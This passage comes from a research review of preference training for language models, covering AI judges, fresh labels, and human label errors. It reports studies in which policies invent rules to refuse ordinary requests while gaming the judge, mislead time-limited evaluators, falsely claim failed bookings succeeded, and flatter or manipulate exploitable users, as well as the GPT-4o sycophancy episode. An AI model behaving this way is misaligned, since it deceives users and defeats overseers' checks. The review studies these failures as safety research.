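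| Responses | Source of the training signal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original labels (ordinary DPO) | 63.3% |
| Fixed | Reward model's probabilities combined with the original labels | 68.0% |
| New in each round | Choices based on the implicit reward | 66.8% |
| New in each round | Choices of the separate reward model (iterative DPO) | 72.7% |
| New in each round | Probabilities from the separate reward model | 74.3% |

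Iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO by 9.4 points. Preference distillation closed half that gap without any new responses, so part of the benefit of a separate judge comes from making better use of the old pairs. New responses labelled by the implicit reward closed just over a third of the gap. The best results needed both new responses and a separate judge.

The separate reward model was also better than the implicit reward at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. A possible explanation comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained both kinds of model on random labels. The implicit reward learned these labels almost perfectly, while the separate reward model stayed near chance. An implicit reward is a sum of terms, one for each token, which gives it far more ways to fit chance patterns in the data than a single score for the whole response. A model that can memorize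 such patterns is likely to rely on some of them when it judges new text. The experiment used one set of learning rates and a 1.4-billion-parameter network, so larger or longer-trained reward models might also memorize random labels.

When the researchers reversed 45% of the training labels, iterative DPO got worse with every round, averaging 19%, then 13%, then 11%. After the third round it won 17% of comparisons with the policy it had started from, while ordinary DPO still won 52%. The reversals were random, but the reward model fitted to them made the same mistakes on every new batch of responses, and the policy learned those mistakes more thoroughly each time.

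### When the policy judges itself

Labelling with the implicit reward is one form of self-judging. If the implicit reward changes along with the policy, a response that DPO has made more likely gets a higher score in the next round, so DPO makes it more likely still. This can happen even when the first increase was a mistake, because nothing in the loop can detect the error.

In the other form, developers prompt the policy to compare its own responses, as they would any general model. If judging is easier than writing, as Swamy and colleagues propose, a policy may be able to learn from its own judgments. But the judge's ability then depends on the policy's, and Guo and colleagues found that, for summaries, a judge of the policy's size was no better than old human labels. Small models can be very poor judges without training. When Dong and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3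 model to judge difficult chat responses, it chose correctly 44% of the time, worse than guessing. The reward model they had trained from the same network chose correctly 65% of the time.

### What a fixed judge can't add

Let $H$ stand for people's preferences, $J$ for a judge with fixed parameters, and $L_1,\dots,L_n$ for the labels it gives during training. For any given set of responses, the labels depend on people's preferences only through the judge. The data-processing inequality, which Swamy and colleagues applied to one-round RLHF, then gives

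$$I(H;L_1,\dots,L_n)\le I(H;J)\qquad\text{for every } n$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A million labels from a fixed judge can't reveal more about people than the judge's parameters already contain. For a reward model, that means what it learned from its human labels, plus a little outside knowledge from its pretrained network.

Extra labels average out random variation in the judge's answers but leave its systematic errors in place. Suppose people have no preference between a short and a long answer, and the judge picks the long one 60% of the time. A hundred labels estimate that 60% to within about 5 points, and 10,000 labels to within half a point, but the correct figure is 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 60% corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.41 for the long answer. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that initially wrote both equally often would end up writing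 the long one 98% of the time.

The best reply is that a strong general model isn't limited to the preference dataset. It was trained on a lot of human writing, including reviews, corrections and arguments about what makes an answer good, so $I(H;J)$ may be much larger than the information in any set of labels a developer could buy. It can also check facts that a hurried annotator would miss. The human ratings of Guo and colleagues' policies support this reply, since raters judged the policies trained with PaLM 2-L's labels to be better than those trained with the human labels in the datasets.

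Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, accept that the knowledge comes from the stronger model but question whether labelling is a good way to transfer it. In many projects, the policy first imitates responses from a weaker model such as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 then acts as the judge. Sharma and colleagues found that this mismatch between the two models accounted for virtually all of the improvement from the reinforcement learning step. Fine-tuning alone, using GPT-4's responses, worked better than the existing two-step methods. Guo and colleagues did not run the equivalent test of fine-tuning their small policy on responses from PaLM 2-L.

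The reply is also weakest for developers of the most capable models, because they have no stronger model to use as a judge. They have to rely on judging being easier than writing, or give the judge more time or information than the policy had.

People can also correct a prompted judge in words. When Guo and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L to prefer helpful and very short responses, the average length fell from about 120 to 40 tokens. Human raters gave these responses 3.26, compared with 4.08 for the original responses and 3.19 for the starting policy's. An instruction like this does add information about what people want, and it costs far less than relabelling a dataset. It only helps with faults that someone has noticed and the judge can recognise.

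### Policies that exploit the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how badly this can go. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with current models, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Each then served as the frozen judge for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement:

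| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |

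Agreement on a fixed test set again did not predict the outcome of training, since the judge with the lowest agreement was one of the two that seemed to work. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

Copying the gold judge's reasoning did not solve over-optimization, although it would appear to from these scores alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests by citing rules it had made up, and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal highly. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the gold judge still gave high scores.

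The policy found the weakness without ever training on the gold judge's own scores, by optimizing against a small model that had learned to reason like the gold judge. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing pairs of responses instead of scoring them. The policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much more capable models. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well there, so how far such tricks transfer varies.

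A strong general model used as a judge can know a great deal about good writing and still have weaknesses that a much smaller policy will find by trial and error. A stronger judge may take longer to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against frozen judges that had no access to the correct answers, and counted how often the judges accepted wrong ones. Within a family of models, policies exploited the weaker judges sooner. The effect of the policy's size was mixed.

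### Judges that change during training

A fixed judge keeps its mistakes, and whether updating it corrects them depends on where the new evidence comes from. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an approach used by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model first learned to act as a critic from existing preference datasets. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it then compares pairs of its own responses using written criteria. Some criteria express general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

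During training, Moonshot also gave the model tasks that a program can mark, and kept updating the critic with the model's latest responses to them. The critic therefore received correct verdicts on text that the current policy had written, which a frozen reward model never does. Moonshot expects the critic's improvement to carry over to tasks without a correct answer. It credits the whole system with gains in creative writing and in understanding what users want, so those gains don't show how much the updates to the critic contributed.

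Training a critic on mathematics problems may also correct some of its errors on other tasks. A critic that has learned to distrust confident but wrong solutions may become more careful about confident claims in an essay. But mathematics problems contain no evidence about whether readers like a poem or whether the critic overrates flattery, so any amount of this training could leave errors of taste uncorrected.

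Other systems update the criteria but not the judge. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads the policy's recent responses and looks for signs of gaming, such as padding an answer with keywords from the criteria. It then recommends either a patch to close a loophole or an upgrade to raise the standard. *RuACT* (2026) deals with criteria that are no longer useful because every response meets them. A model proposes narrower versions, the judge applies them to $G$ current responses, and the system keeps up to three that at least one response passes and at least one fails. The new criteria split the old one's weight, so the requirement's total weight doesn't increase.

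This keeps the scores from becoming uniform, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from, but it doesn't ensure the criteria are right. A model proposes the criteria in both systems, and one that separates responses by an irrelevant feature passes *RuACT*'s test as easily as one that separates them by quality.

### Sharing the work with people

Developers can also keep people involved and use a model to make each human judgement go further. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling by their agreement with an earlier set of human labels:

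| Labelling method | Objective tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant examples retrieved for each case | 93% | 84% |

The model helped most on objective tasks, where it could look things up. It made almost no difference on the other tasks without retrieval. Labels from the mixed methods also matched the earlier labels more often than labels from a language model alone. These figures measure label quality, so they don't show how a policy trained on the labels would behave.

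Another option is to let the model label the easy pairs and send only the hard ones to people. This saves money if the model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, but models are often confident in their systematic errors. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model gives the bad response C a 95% chance of beating B, so people who label only close calls would never judge C. Having people also label a small random sample of pairs offers some protection. Once the policy writes C 46% of the time, ten random pairs have about a 99.9% chance of including at least one comparison between C and another response.

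People can also give the judge more than a choice between two responses. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert writes detailed comments on a limited number of responses, and these guide a cheaper judge that scores the rest. One experiment trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research, with another copy of Haiku as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. It measured how much the comments closed the gap between training on Haiku's unaided scores and training directly on the expert's scores. A paragraph of criticism can convey far more than one preference label, so this is a promising use of scarce human time. However, because the expert was a model, the experiment tests how efficiently one model can learn another's judgement. Human experts may be less consistent and harder to learn from.

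### Where checkable rewards help

The problem largely goes away when a program can decide whether a response is correct. Whether a calculation is right doesn't depend on how unusual the response is, so the check is as reliable at the end of training as at the beginning. Kimi K2's training used such checks for mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, where code had to pass tests. The policies in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* could earn reward for wrong answers only because the judges had no correct answers to compare them with.

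Passing a check doesn't guarantee a good response, however. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, or work only for the cases tested, and a correct final answer can follow from a faulty argument. A program can check whether a reply follows some instructions, such as a word limit, but not others, such as a requested tone. Moonshot used programs for the first kind of instruction and a language model for the second. It added another check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, because a judge might accept the claim.

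For advice, explanation, style and most decisions about what to refuse, no such program exists, so training still depends on a judge.

### What simulated labellers measure

In most recent experiments on fresh labels, a model both supplies the labels and measures the result. Asghari and colleagues' simulator filled both roles, as did the gold models in Wolf and colleagues' work and in the preference distillation experiments. The results therefore show how well a policy scored with a particular model. They don't show whether people would agree with that model's scores, which becomes harder to judge as the policy moves towards responses that the model scores highly.

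Using a different model for the final evaluation gives some protection. Guo and colleagues did this and also collected human ratings. Their evaluator, Gemini Pro, preferred the online summaries 82% of the time, and people preferred them 78% of the time if ties count as half. But Liu and colleagues' policy misled GPT-4.1 too, even though GPT-4.1 was a different model from the judges they used.

Comparing an AI judge's ratings with human ratings is the better test, especially on responses from the trained policy. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, the stage of training or the AI judge's score. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786, against 0.807). But it rated some kinds of response as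 less harmful than they did, so they relied on it for changes over training and not for absolute levels. The check covers one judge on one kind of question, so it is weak evidence about judges of helpfulness or style.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which human raters overturned a gain that an AI judge had reported. This is only weak evidence that the gains are real, because few of the studies asked people to rate the trained policies at all. Human evaluation doesn't have to involve a large sample. Guo and colleagues seem to have needed fewer than 100 prompts per task, and Liu and colleagues found out what their best-scoring policy was doing by reading 100 of its outputs.

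## Errors in the human labels themselves

Human ratings are the best check on an AI judge, but people can be wrong too. Fresh labels bring a reward model closer to what labellers choose, which may differ from what is good. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score for a response and $h$ the score that would match the labellers' actual choices. Let $t$ be the score that would match their choices if they followed the instructions without mistakes, and $q$ the quality the developer wants. Then

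$$\hat r-q=\underbrace{(\hat r-h)}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{(h-t)}_{\text{judgement error}}+\underbrace{(t-q)}_{\text{task error}}$$

In a prediction error, the reward model wrongly predicts how the labeller would judge a response. In a judgement error, the labeller misjudges the response, for example by missing a false claim in a fluent answer. In a task error, the developer asks the labeller the wrong question, such as which answer people enjoy more rather than which will help them.

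New labels measure $h$, so they reduce only the prediction error. In the earlier three-response example, C is worth −2 and the reward model scores it 4. Suppose C is so persuasive that labellers would rate it 2. New labels then lower its score from 4 to 2, and at $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy writes C 1.5% of the time instead of 46%. But at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy still writes C 98% of the time, and more labels from the same people won't change that.

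Further rounds can make judgement errors worse, because training changes which mistakes labellers see. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers contain an obvious mistake, which labellers catch 90% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which they catch 30% of the time. Labellers then approve 40% of the wrong answers. If training replaces the obvious mistakes with subtle ones, they approve 70%, even though they are as careful as before, and training on new labels for those answers mostly reinforces the mistakes.

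### Summaries that copied the source

The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained with 60,000 fresh labels copied most of their sentences, yet people liked the summaries very much:

| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Preferred to the human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
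| Accurate summaries out of 30, as judged by the researchers | 26 | 29 |

Part of this comes from how the task was set up. Labellers were instructed to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but the instructions didn't cover copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. A model fine-tuned on reference summaries paraphrased more, and it was accurate in only 8 and 19 cases out of 30.

Labellers preferred copied text to summaries that people had written, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers saved time by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source. The researchers didn't notice because online labelling came with weaker quality checks. Labellers may also have preferred copied text because the researchers cut long posts and articles to 500 tokens, so a reference summary could mention something that the labeller never saw.

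The agreement rates may reflect a shared habit among the labellers. The paper's text gives 46% as the rate at which the researchers agreed with labellers on TL;DR comparisons, where guessing among four summaries would give 25%. Its table gives 38% for that rate and 46% for agreement between labellers. The table is probably right, because the text's figure for the sentiment task also matches the table's rate between labellers. If so, labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers on summaries, but less on sentiment. The researchers' figures have a margin of 5 points, so this is only suggestive.

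During training, the share of summaries that opened with the same three words as the source rose from 1% to 28% on TL;DR and from 10% to 78% on CNN/Daily Mail. That comparison leaves out the fixed-label policy, so it doesn't show whether fresh labels made the copying worse.

### Answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes that, unlike copying, people miss even when they look for them. One policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another policy wrote programs, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to test each one.

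After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' own accuracy fell:

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
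| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points and refer to the last column. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

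Wen and colleagues kept the reward fixed, so they didn't test fresh labels. But their evaluators' verdicts suggest that, in the first setting, these people would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers if asked for new labels. Taking a majority vote would not help. If each of three evaluators independently approves a wrong answer with probability 0.65, the majority approves it 72% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that quality control often relies on agreement between raters, but shared working conditions can bias all of them in the same direction, and their agreement then doesn't show that the labels are right.

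The reason the policies became so misleading is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

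The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long source either, and that truncation is common in training software.

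Even if the criticism is right, the evaluators still made mistakes. The study is good evidence that a policy's outputs can mislead people who are paid to be careful, but weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training produces such outputs. The programming experiment had milder truncation, but its training reward came from unit tests rather than human labels.

### Training on users' reactions

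A policy usually has no information about the paid labellers who rate its responses. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and their reactions are free to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to simulated users and was retrained in rounds on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Each round used feedback on the latest policy's responses.

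Within a few rounds, the policy was telling users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. The users couldn't see the error message, so they approved these responses by mistake. The policy also encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted support for them. Those users knew what they were approving, so the mistake was treating their approval as the goal. New feedback corrected neither problem because each round rewarded the same behaviour again.

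Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth). The researchers prompted the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the experiment shows what happens if some people react this way but doesn't measure how many do.

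*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. An AI classifier found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, most commonly through sycophantic validation. Conversations flagged as potentially disempowering received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the simulated reactions are plausible.

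A live experiment at Meta comes closest to separating a prediction error from a task error. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate. They then trained three versions that differed in the weight on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users:

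| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But people often give a heart to a cheerful message that closes a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. More labels of the same kind would show the same pattern. Some of the problem may still have been prediction error. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Those goodbyes probably earned few hearts, so new labels might have corrected the error.

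### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident.

The fuller one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, most offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response.

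The cause is less certain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, states flatly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account offers only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to test its effect.

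The accounts also omit how recent the ratings were, so the episode isn't a test of fresh labels. But the users in the trial were judging the new model's own responses, and using their approval as fresh training labels would probably have reinforced the behaviour.

### How a small bias grows

Labellers' slight preference for agreement can grow during training in the same way as an AI judge's slight preference for long answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions. For a prompt that implies a false belief, let $A(y)$ be 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the optimal policy for a reward $r$, the rate of agreement changes by

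$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger exponential weights. Suppose labellers choose agreement over correction 55% of the time and the reward model learns this perfectly. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy's rate of agreement with false beliefs would rise from 20% to 65%.

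When optimization is weak, the direction depends only on the average reward of each group. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, the gap between those averages equals

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. The strength of the preferences matters as well as their number. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine tenths of such pairs but choose correction 99% of the time in the rest, $B$ is slightly negative and weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

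Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-$n$ sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

### How much the labels explain

The researchers measured that 30% to 40% in reward models, whose preference for agreement might exceed that of the people who trained them, so it is not the share of sycophancy that comes from labellers. Earlier work that Shapira and colleagues cite does provide direct evidence of a bias in people. It found that labellers tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows that models can exaggerate such preferences. It compared preference models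 with human judgements on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and found the models badly calibrated to what people preferred. Training on constructed counterexamples reduced the mismatch, so better data can help with that part of the problem.

None of these studies measures how much of the error came from the labels. The labels' role is clearest in the copied summaries and the extra hearts, because people's own choices favoured these faults. In the GPT-4o case, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings, the other changes or the way OpenAI combined them.

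A study could measure the share of failures caused by label errors by taking a trained policy's bad responses and collecting three judgements of each: the reward model's score, an ordinary labeller's choice and a careful expert's verdict. Where the reward model and the expert disagree, the failure is a label error if the labeller agrees with the reward model and a prediction error if the labeller agrees with the expert. Wen and colleagues had everything needed to do this for their two tasks but did not split the failures this way, and their training set-up would have made the result hard to generalize.

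### Getting better judgements

Once someone notices a task error, better instructions can correct it. For example, labellers could have been told from the start to mark down summaries for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of several. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst but still agree that both flaws are real.

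Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour responses that share it. Bai and colleagues' data may have had this problem, since their crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations, but nobody appears to have tested the conjecture. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement from increasing, which is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. The penalty requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

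Expert labellers should make fewer judgement errors, but there is little recent evidence that they do. The GPT-4o testers felt a vague unease that ordinary users did not, but they didn't identify sycophancy. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience, yet their error rate still rose by 14 points. A search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that trained one policy on expert labels and another on non-expert labels.

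AI assistance might help people catch more errors by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tried these methods on actively misleading errors, and the search for this report found no later trial that tested them on such errors during preference training. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 study, labels made with AI help matched earlier human labels more often, but agreement with those labels can't reveal mistakes the earlier labellers also made.

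Using a model to filter out bad feedback has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful responses before each round of training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour.

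The remaining option is to ask people to judge advice later, when they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) imitates this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a response. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this served users better than immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results in its two accounts of the episode.

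Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict than immediate reactions. If labelers wait until the outcome is known, the policy may have changed by then, and their labels may describe responses it no longer produces. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the labels are then only as accurate as the simulator's predictions.
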